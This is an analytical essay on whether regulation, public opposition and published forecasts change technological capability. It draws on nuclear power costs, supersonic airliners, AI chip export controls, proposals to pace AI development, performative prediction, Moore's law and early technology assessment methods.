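Even a laboratory that didn't need customers would need chips, electricity and planning permission, all of which governments and voters can withhold. Whether that changes capability depends on what they restrict.

A law can block a use of AI while developers go on improving their systems, as a ban on using AI to refuse insurance claims would. A capability forecast that ignores politics could still be accurate under such a ban, at least until lost sales reduced research budgets. A law can also slow progress, as a cap on training compute would, and the forecast would then predict advances too early. Or a law can change which capabilities developers work on. If every claims system had to give reasons that a claimant could check, engineers who would have worked on accuracy would work on explanations instead, and the forecast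 might predict the wrong abilities.

### Nuclear power

American reactors became far more expensive as utilities built more of them, and analysts have argued for decades about how much of the rise regulators caused. They usually compare overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors built worldwide. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of their 2016 paper, calls the United States an outlier and concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

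Later figures support them on the differences between countries. In the table, those for the United States, France and China come from Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, and those for Japan and South Korea, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt, from Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

| Country | Overnight cost of new reactors |
|---|---|
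| United States | Rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s |
| France | At least doubled over the same period |
| Japan | Fell to $1,300–2,400 in the 1970s, then rose to $2,200–5,700 |
| South Korea | Fell from about $3,500 (1972) to $1,690 (1997), then rose to as much as $2,060 |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since |

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the original paper's seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that the South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, without an independent audit. They also objected that they could not check the data, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download.

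Their main objection was to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. If a utility borrows at 10 per cent and spends evenly throughout construction, interest adds about 30 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 90 per cent to one that takes twelve. Koomey and Hultman's earlier paper, *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007), used the cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, which includes financing. The paper compared 99 American reactors with projections for new ones and found some of the projections far enough below the historical median to need special justification.

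The evidence that regulation made reactors slower and more expensive to build is mostly about timing. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already under construction. Reactors under construction at the time and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus adds that reactors cost about 25 per cent more and took over two years longer after a court decision in 1971 forced regulators to rewrite their environmental rules. According to Pielke, builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

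But costs were already climbing steeply before the accident. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank, they rose 190 per cent across the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before Three Mile Island. Even if the 1971 ruling accounts for all of Nordhaus's 25 per cent, most of the 190 per cent rise needs another explanation.

The plants that came after the accident also had other problems. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, note that demand for electricity grew by 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s and by about 3 per cent a year after that. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980. A utility with too many power stations and expensive loans had good reason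 to build slowly, so some of the delays and extra costs that followed the accident would probably have happened anyway. About 40 per cent of the cancelled reactors were cancelled before 1979. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs, but dispute that they were the main reason the industry declined.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the causes directly by dividing plant costs into 61 accounts. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Pielke links this figure closely to regulation, and some of the extra supervision existed to satisfy inspectors. But indirect costs also include payroll taxes and the wages of managers who ran their sites badly. In a survey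 of workers at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, and attributed 27 per cent of the lost time to missing materials and tools.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also assigned a cause to each cost increase for one component, the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Safety staff interfering with work on site accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the rise in the building's cost from 1976 to 2017. That share leaves out redesigns that engineers made partly for safety, so regulation's total effect on the building was probably larger. But the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total, and its purpose is safety, so the share cannot be applied to the rest of the plant. Regulation clearly caused a substantial part of the American cost rise, but no study has isolated how much.

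Higher costs can reduce capability as well as use. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of case studies, suggests that by limiting construction, regulators and protesters also stopped engineers from learning to build reactors cheaply and safely. This argument applies Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, but the American record fits that law badly. Across 107 plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity, and that the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four most common designs. Experience had not been lowering costs during the construction boom, so the end of the boom can't have prevented much cost-reducing learning.

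Stopping construction altogether seems to have done more damage, because the country became worse at building reactors even though its engineers still understood them. The only two reactors both started and finished in the United States this century, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, together cost about $35 billion. A government review attributed the overruns partly to an inexperienced workforce, after thirty years in which almost nobody had started building a reactor. Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3.

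Other countries kept building reactors, and China now completes one in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. A forecaster in 1970 who ignored politics would therefore have been very wrong about what an American utility could buy in 2010, but less wrong about the best reactor anyone in the world could build. Concern about safety also redirected engineering, and reactors gained a new capability even as their price rose. Westinghouse's AP1000, the design used at Vogtle, can cool itself in an emergency with less help from its operators. This required a separate steel shell, five times as thick as the earlier steel liner.

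### Supersonic airliners

In the 1930s, the Douglas DC-3 carried passengers at about 330 kilometres an hour. By 1960, the Boeing 707 flew almost three times as fast, and the Anglo-French Concorde, which first flew in 1969, cruised at more than 2,100 kilometres an hour. Airline passengers today fly at about the speed of the 707, although a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected routine supersonic travel by the 1980s.

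At the end of 1966, the American government chose Boeing to build a larger and faster rival to Concorde, and it paid most of the development costs. Opponents objected to the expense, to possible damage to the ozone layer and to the sonic boom, the loud noise heard on the ground when an aircraft flies faster than sound. The government had tested more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months in 1964, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, leaving two prototypes unfinished. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

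At first, the 1973 ban restricted how supersonic aircraft were used without changing what they could do. Concorde entered service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. For a while in 1979 and 1980, the airline Braniff also flew it between Washington and Dallas, where it had to stay below the speed of sound even though it was capable of flying as fast as it did over the ocean.

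The 1971 vote, by contrast, stopped a capability before it existed. Opposition may not have been the only cause, because Boeing had struggled with the design and in 1968 had abandoned its swinging wings as too heavy. The economics were also poor. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the overland ban took effect and before that year's oil crisis, although they could see the ban coming. Only fourteen Concordes ever entered airline service. With so few sales, the manufacturers dropped a planned version with quieter engines and a longer range, which might have attracted more customers.

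When British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, no airline could offer supersonic travel at any price. Air forces had kept and improved their own supersonic aircraft, so the loss was limited to airliners. It was still a loss of capability, even by the AI Impacts survey's one-year test of feasibility, because no manufacturer in 2010 could have delivered a supersonic airliner in anywhere near a year.

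The ban also changed what engineers worked on. Because loud supersonic flight was illegal over land, American researchers concentrated on aircraft shaped to soften the boom. NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025, is meant to test whether people on the ground will accept the quieter sound. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban, more than half a century after it began.

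### Does technology follow its own course?

Some people think cases like these are exceptions. In October 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a determinist argument called *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It compares humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival.

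Barnett and colleagues infer that each invention follows soon after the discoveries it depends on. They base this partly on how often several people invent the same thing at once. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies that had no contact with each other also made similar discoveries, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did with irrigation and the number zero. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

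Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much, which makes capabilities easier to forecast. When five laboratories are close to the same result, one failure will hardly change the date. Hall and Héroult independently invented the same aluminium smelting process in 1886, but nobody was trying to stop them. We can learn little from their success about how quickly people invent things that a government forbids or the public hates.

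Barnett and colleagues address the obvious counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Supersonic airliners also have a substitute, since slower jets reach the same airports. Human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, and it became feasible only about a generation ago. They expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, because a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

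Katja Grace, who also led the AI Impacts survey, had argued against this kind of view three years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that people had slowed drastically over safety or ethics. She also criticized the habit of treating any nonzero force as irresistible and any temporary delay as no delay at all. In reality, she wrote, these things come in "actual finite quantities".

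That point matters more for forecasting than the list does, because Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible. Their claim is about whether humanity will develop a technology, but a forecaster has to say when. If public opposition delayed an AI capability from 2035 to 2060, their claim would still hold, but a forecast of 2035 would be wrong by 25 years.

Other critics reject the determinism as well as its relevance. Drago (2025) argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. In a forum comment, Jan Kulveit objects that humanity may be getting better at acting together, in which case past failures to steer technology are a poor guide to the future.

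Some examples of restraint show more about capability than others. AI Impacts has closely investigated three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists others that its researchers find plausible but have not studied. The table sorts some of these cases, and two from Grace's list (strep A vaccines and human cloning), by what people held back.

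| Case | What people held back | Capability or use? |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Experiments in reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | Capability, since nobody has found out how well it would work |
| Strep A vaccines | Human trials in the United States, from the 1970s to the 2000s | Capability |
| Human cloning | Research as well as use | Capability |
| Nuclear power | Building plants | Use at first, then the ability to build |
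| Deliberate infection in covid vaccine trials | A faster way to test vaccines | Mostly use, since the vaccines already existed |
| Genetically modified crops and fracking | Use in some countries | Use, since other countries continued to develop them |

Restraint on geoengineering came mostly from scientists and activists, and little from the law. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists nonetheless avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Such a taboo would be much harder to establish in AI, where many thousands of people have already built careers. AI Impacts also doubts that the incentives in its cases were as strong as the totals suggest, because much of the benefit would have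 gone to the public and no company could have charged for it. This problem applies less to AI companies, which can charge for the benefits they provide.

### Restrictions on AI

The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022 and have been revised several times, are the closest thing to a deliberate attempt to slow AI capability. They seem to have had a large effect on China's compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

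The gap in models is much smaller. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, is about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released, so the gap between laboratories is probably wider.

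A rough calculation suggests how Chinese developers can train such good models with so little compute. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September 2026. If an H100 chip and its share of the server need 1.35 kilowatts, that could power about 700,000 of them, and 7 per cent of that is 49,000. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, takes about 70 million chip-hours, which 49,000 chips could supply in two months. The controls therefore leave Chinese developers able to train a strong model, but with far less compute for experiments and for serving customers. If better methods come from experiments, the damage should grow over time, and a lag of a few months in 2026 can't rule that out.

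Nobody has measured how capable Chinese models would be without the controls. Their developers might have led, or they might have been just as far behind for other reasons. The controls have also redirected some effort towards Chinese chips. In December 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said Huawei's chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

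American voters have begun to restrict compute at home. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

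A month later, it is too early to see any effect on AI capability. Developers can move to other towns or countries, and the measures do not affect sites already in operation. If moving delayed every new site by six months, compute would reach each level six months later, and the capabilities that depend on it would be delayed by about as long. The effect would be much larger if developers ran out of places to build, because compute would then grow more slowly year after year.

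State laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These rules don't limit the size of the models developers may train. The laws could slow capability indirectly, for instance if a published incident frightened investors or led to a stricter law, but no one has measured such an effect.

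### What a 90-day wait would do

Some people who build AI have asked governments to slow it down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI labs, and let the government block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

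Amodei opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

The wait targets AI's contribution to AI research, so it would affect capability itself. If each generation of models takes about six months to build, ten generations take about 5 years. If all work on the next generation stopped during the wait, a 90-day wait would raise the total to about 7.5 years, and a 60-day wait would raise it to about 6.7.

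Work would not really stop, because the staff and the older models could carry on. If they work at a fraction u of the speed they would reach with the new model's help, then

time per generation = 180 + 90 × (1 − u) days

For example, if the new model would double their speed, u is one half. They complete 45 days' worth of work during the wait, and the generation takes 45 days longer than it would have.

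| How much the new model speeds up the work | Delay per generation | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 18 days | 5.5 years |
| 2 times | 45 days | 6.25 years |
| 10 times | 81 days | 7.25 years |
| No work is possible without it | 90 days | 7.5 years |

The same rule therefore slows progress only slightly when each new model is a modest help to researchers, and much more once researchers depend on it. People who disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research will also disagree about how much the wait would delay progress.

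A fixed wait also matters more if progress is accelerating. Suppose the first generation takes 180 days and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the last. Ten generations then take about 2.2 years without a wait and 4.7 years with ten full waits of 90 days. The waits add the same two and a half years as before, but now they more than double the total. A forecaster who expects slow progress would make a moderate error by leaving out Amodei's proposal, but one who expects AI to improve itself rapidly needs to estimate how likely Congress is to pass it.

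## Can a forecast change what it predicts?

Members of Congress voting on Amodei's proposal may read forecasts of how fast AI will improve. If a forecast of rapid progress persuades them to pass it, progress will be slower than predicted. An investor who reads the same forecast may put money into AI companies and speed progress up. This feedback can start before a capability exists, because people act on what they expect.

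*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines the term as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In Merton's example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because they rush to withdraw their money. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. People often use the term more loosely, for any forecast that makes its own outcome more likely.

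In a footnote, Merton called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", in which people respond to a prediction in ways that stop it coming true. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the forecast looks wrong afterwards, even though it helped to stop the epidemic. A track record can therefore make a forecaster look worse than they deserve, or better, since whoever started the rumour about the bank can point to its collapse as proof.

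### Can a forecast stay correct after publication?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. But *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election polls the same year showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance.

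Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that AI will be able to process complex insurance claims by 2035. The higher the number, the harder people press for limits on AI training, so that after publication

true probability = 0.8 − 0.5p

If she publishes 0.8, the true probability falls to 0.4, and if she publishes 0.4, it is 0.6. Her forecast is correct only if the number she publishes, p, equals the true probability under the resulting pressure, 0.8 − 0.5p. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p gives 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53.

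Some published forecast will be correct if the true probability responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. The true probability must lie between 0 and 1, so it is at least as high as a forecast of 0 and no higher than a forecast of 1. Since it doesn't jump as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the forecast at some point. Grunberg and Modigliani proved a more general version, for several variables at once, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from topology.

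The forecaster cannot get the correct number from the proof alone. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that she would have to know the whole response, including how far people will believe her. In the example, if readers react only half as strongly as she expects, the true probability is 0.8 − 0.25p, and the correct number is 0.64. Her 0.53 would then be too low by about 13 points. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

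With many similar cases, she could find the number by trial and error. If she starts at 0.8 and then each time publishes the frequency she has just observed, her forecasts will be 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, approaching 0.53. A lender with thousands of borrowers can learn this way, but a forecaster of AI milestones can't, because each milestone arrives only once.

Now suppose that Congress will pass a strict law if the published probability is 0.5 or more. The true probability is 0.7 without the law and 0.2 with it. If she publishes a number below 0.5, Congress does nothing and the true probability is 0.7. If she publishes 0.5 or more, Congress passes the law and the true probability is 0.2, so no number she publishes can be correct.

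Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that even here a forecaster can be right on average if she picks her number at random. Suppose she publishes 0.5 in four cases out of ten and 0.499 in the other six. Congress acts only in the first four, so the event's overall probability is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.5, which is almost exactly her average forecast. But the event happens 20 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.5 and 70 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.499, so neither forecast is accurate on its own. The method also makes a law depend on a forecaster's random choice, which few people would want.

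Legislatures are rarely so mechanical. If the chance of the law rises steadily from zero at a published forecast of 0.45 to certainty at 0.55, the response is continuous and the correct forecast is about 0.49. A forecaster who started at 0.7 would not find it by trial and error, because her revisions would alternate between 0.2 and 0.7 forever. She would do better to publish two conditional forecasts, 0.7 without the law and 0.2 with it, since neither becomes wrong when Congress decides.

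### Is a correct forecast the best one?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then sees that its model no longer fits the data and retrains it.

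Retraining stops when a model is performatively stable, which means that no other model would better predict the data that results once people have responded to it. In the first insurance example, 0.53 is stable. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is measured on the data it gives rise to. Stable and optimal models can differ because stability treats people's response to the current forecast as fixed, even though a different forecast would have led to a different response.

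Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast, 0.75, matches the true probability and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 is too high, because the true probability is then only 0.77, but it makes the coin more predictable, so its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.1833. Someone who rewards forecasters only for small errors may therefore reward them for pushing events towards certainty. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable point can even have the largest error of all the available models.

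A stable forecast may also be bad for the people it concerns. Suppose Merton's bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if a trusted analyst publishes any figure below 50 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance if she publishes anything higher. Forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent would both be correct, but depositors would be far more likely to lose their money if she published the second. In the insurance example, someone who feared the capability could publish a probability of 1 and cut the true chance to 0.3, while someone who wanted it could publish 0 and raise the chance to 0.8. Both forecasts would be dishonest, and readers who realised this would respond less to the next one.

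### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, plotted five points on a graph showing that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, from about 60 components to about 65,000. The prediction proved quite accurate. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

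Moore later thought that the law had begun to affect the industry. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he said that "in one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

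That can hardly explain the first ten years. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, reports Moore's recollection that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his forecast. Mollick also shows that the law's reputation comes partly from Moore and others changing its rate and the kind of chip it covered as the industry changed. Moore's 1975 graph left out the years 1965 to 1968, when no product came close to the limit of what factories could make. In 1977 his colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in popular articles without explaining the choice of chips, so progress looked smoother than it had been.

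In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Flamm (2004) thinks Moore's law may have worked through the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each company expected its rivals to release new chips on the Moore's law schedule and believed it had to do the same, even if a slower schedule for everyone would have been more profitable. In Palacio-Vera's terms, the companies were "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. If trackers fully believe a forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.

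In the 1990s the industry made the schedule explicit in a national "roadmap", hosted by SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers that the Defense Department partly funded. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government drew it up. It set out which technologies the next generation of chips would need and when, and identified the missing ones that could hold up the rest. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Intel, argues that Moore and his associates set up the roadmaps to control the pace of innovation, because Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time.

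Flamm's account makes it possible to compare three of the roadmaps with what followed.

| Roadmap | Schedule it called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | A new generation every three years | The 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early |
| 1997 | The 180-nanometre generation after two years | It arrived in 1999 |
| 1999 | A return to a longer cycle | The 130-nanometre generation arrived in 2001, after two years |

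If the roadmaps only described progress, the pace would have been the same without them. If they coordinated it, a change in the published schedule should have changed the pace even when the technology and competition stayed the same, and suppliers should have moved money towards the obstacles the roadmaps listed. The table gives little evidence that companies simply followed the published dates. The industry sped up before the 1997 roadmap called for it, and didn't slow down when the 1999 roadmap called for that. But SEMATECH had already made shorter cycles a priority in 1992, so its members may have caused the early arrival that was then built into the 1997 roadmap.

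Both misses were in the same direction. Moore said each company tried to get ahead of the curve, and in a race a published date may become the date to beat. But growing competition from South Korea and Taiwan could also have sped up the industry without any roadmap. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the speedup came from coordinating research and how much from announcing new targets, which gave suppliers a reason to believe the cycle would shorten.

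Whether the roadmaps sped up chip progress matters to anyone who treats that progress as independent of forecasts. Flamm calculates that the cost of a component falls by about 30 per cent a year with a three-year cycle and 41 per cent with a two-year cycle. After twelve years, components would be about eight times cheaper under the faster cycle than under the slower one. If the roadmaps caused even a quarter of that change in pace, a forecast that left them out would have been noticeably wrong.

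### The effects of publishing AI timelines

Short AI timelines could raise investment in the same way. A company that expects its rivals to have systems able to do most office work by 2030 has a reason to order chips now, even if it would prefer everyone to wait. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasting models based on compute increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. Short timelines can also lead to calls for restraint, such as the proposals to pace AI development or Kokotajlo's recommendation of an international slowdown.

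The evidence for both effects is mostly circumstantial. Timelines shortened between 2023 and 2025 while spending on AI rose steeply, but AI systems also improved and brought in more revenue, which could explain both changes. An investor impressed by a new model may buy shares and shorten her own timeline without being influenced by any published forecast. People who called for restraint had also seen the models, so they too may have been responding to the models rather than to forecasts.

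To measure the effect of forecasts, a researcher would need forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to AI. The AI Impacts survey provides two, because it put high-level machine intelligence 17 or 34 years away depending on how the question was worded. The researcher could show one result to a random half of a group of fund managers and the other result to the rest, then compare how the two halves invested. The same experiment with legislators could compare which bills they supported. Neither experiment would detect slower effects, such as a change in what a whole industry takes for granted.

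A simple equation shows what such an experiment would have to estimate:

true probability = q + k(p − m)

Here q is the probability of the capability by some date if nobody publishes the forecast, p is the published probability, and m is the probability that influential readers already had in mind. The strength of readers' response is k, which is positive if investment outweighs restraint and negative if restraint outweighs investment. The correct p is (q − km) ÷ (1 − k). If q is 50 per cent and m is 20 per cent, the correct p is 57.5 per cent when k is 0.2 and 45 per cent when k is −0.2. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore differ by 12.5 percentage points because they disagree about how readers will respond.

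A condition such as the AI Futures Project's, that nobody deliberately slows AI down, only partly accounts for a forecast's effect on what it predicts. It covers the case where the forecast provokes a law that slows AI down, because the forecast then no longer applies. But if the forecast attracts investors, the capability may come earlier than predicted even though the condition still holds.

### Which forecasts have enough readers?

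A sceptic can reply that this makes almost no difference, because hardly anyone acts on a forecast. Most forecasts appear in papers or on websites that few investors or legislators read, and many repeat what their readers already believe, so that p is close to m. If k is 0.01 in the example, the correct forecast is 50.3 per cent instead of 50. No forecaster can estimate the chance of a new AI capability that precisely, so she can reasonably ignore her own influence.

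Most individual forecasts have too few readers to change what they predict, but a few readers can be enough if they control a great deal of money or computing power. An election poll can affect the result by influencing a handful of donors, even if ordinary voters never see it. An AI timeline that persuades the heads of two laboratories could affect AI development more than one that a million people read and forget.

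Forecasts by people who can help make them come true are also exceptions. When the head of an AI company says that a capability will arrive by 2028, staff may treat the date as a deadline, and investors may ask about it every quarter. The companies that wrote the chip roadmaps could help make them come true because they also built the chips. An official forecast can also have a large effect if a law or a company's safety policy requires action once the forecast passes a threshold. In that case, there may be no single number that would be correct if published.

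The effects of many forecasts can also add up, even if each is negligible. If a hundred forecasters publish similar dates, each with a k of 0.002, they together have about as much effect as one forecaster with a k of 0.2. Each can ignore her own influence, but she still has to estimate how investors and governments will respond to the other ninety-nine.

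## What happened when technology assessment offices used the split?

The US Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Technology assessment means describing a technology, projecting its development and tracing its effects on society, including unintended ones. An early method put these tasks in the same order as the split, and enough time has passed to compare some of the forecasts with events.

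### Early warning for Congress

Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut congressman who did most to create OTA, wanted Congress to have early warning of technology's side effects, especially those on the environment. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress as a whole cared more about getting technical advice independent of the executive branch, which had far more experts to call on in disputes over projects such as the supersonic airliner.

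Larry Ruff, an economist, told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies were too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even those in the past. He would have made polluters pay a fee and left the rest to the market. If Ruff was right, engineers could still predict what a technology would be able to do, but no committee could predict its effects. Other critics feared the idea was regulation in disguise and called it "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that the Office of Technology Assessment would inform Congress, not regulate. Kunkle finds that Congress then kept fairly tight control of the office, so it mostly answered questions from committees instead of looking for dangers on its own.

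### The MITRE procedure

In May 1970, before OTA existed, the White House's Office of Science and Technology and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company, began looking for a general method. They tried one out on car emissions, industrial enzymes, sea farming and water pollution, and MITRE paid for a fifth trial, on computer networks. O'Neill (1971), in *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, reports on the computer trial and lists the method's seven steps:

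1. Define the task.
2. Describe the technology, including its probable future state.
3. State assumptions about society, such as its economy, laws and values.
4. Identify the areas of life that the technology may affect.
5. Make a preliminary analysis of the effects.
6. List what governments and others could do about them.
7. Revise and complete the analysis of the effects.

An analyst who follows these steps projects the technology before deciding what to assume about society. In step 7, she revises the projected effects after considering what governments might do, but none of the steps involves revising the projection of the technology.

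O'Neill had trouble separating capabilities from consequences. His list of breakthroughs that computing needed included voice input and cheap terminals, but also greater political acceptance and a workable answer to the privacy problem. He also wrote that a social condition can speed up or slow down a technology and then be changed by it. For example, a national policy of propping up the transport industry might prevent the development of computer links that let people work from home. If the links did develop, they could change where people lived and how much transport they needed.

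He had planned to finish with a forecast of computing's effects, but decided that it would be "quite presumptuous" to base one on other people's speculations. He thought a proper forecast would need a set of models with feedback between technology and society. He had only six months of one person's time, so he published a table of 70 predictions from a dozen sources. Four of them, all from a 1968 forecast by the consultants Parsons and Williams, are easy to check.

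| Prediction | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Most doctors have computer terminals for consultation | Early 1980s | Most American practices had no electronic records until about 2010 |
| Existing industry needs half as many workers | Late 1980s | American manufacturing employed about as many people in 1989 as in 1968 |
| Employers' terminals send tax payments automatically | 1982–1990 | The US Treasury opened its electronic tax payment system in 1996 |
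| Cars with automatic pilots are in widespread use | Late 1990s | Drivers still steered nearly every car on the road |

These predictions failed for different reasons. Engineers in 1980 could have put a terminal in every surgery, but few doctors wanted one. In 1999, the technology wasn't ready for anyone to sell a car that drove itself in ordinary traffic. A single date for "widespread use" doesn't show whether the forecasters misjudged the technology or its buyers. Four of the 70 predictions are also too few to show how often the experts were wrong, and some of the others came true, such as the prediction that computer networks would move money between accounts.

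Forecasts of adoption differed widely even over a few years. O'Neill cites one forecast of 1 to 2 million terminals linked to computers by 1974, and another, from General Electric, of 1 to 1.5 million in 1980.

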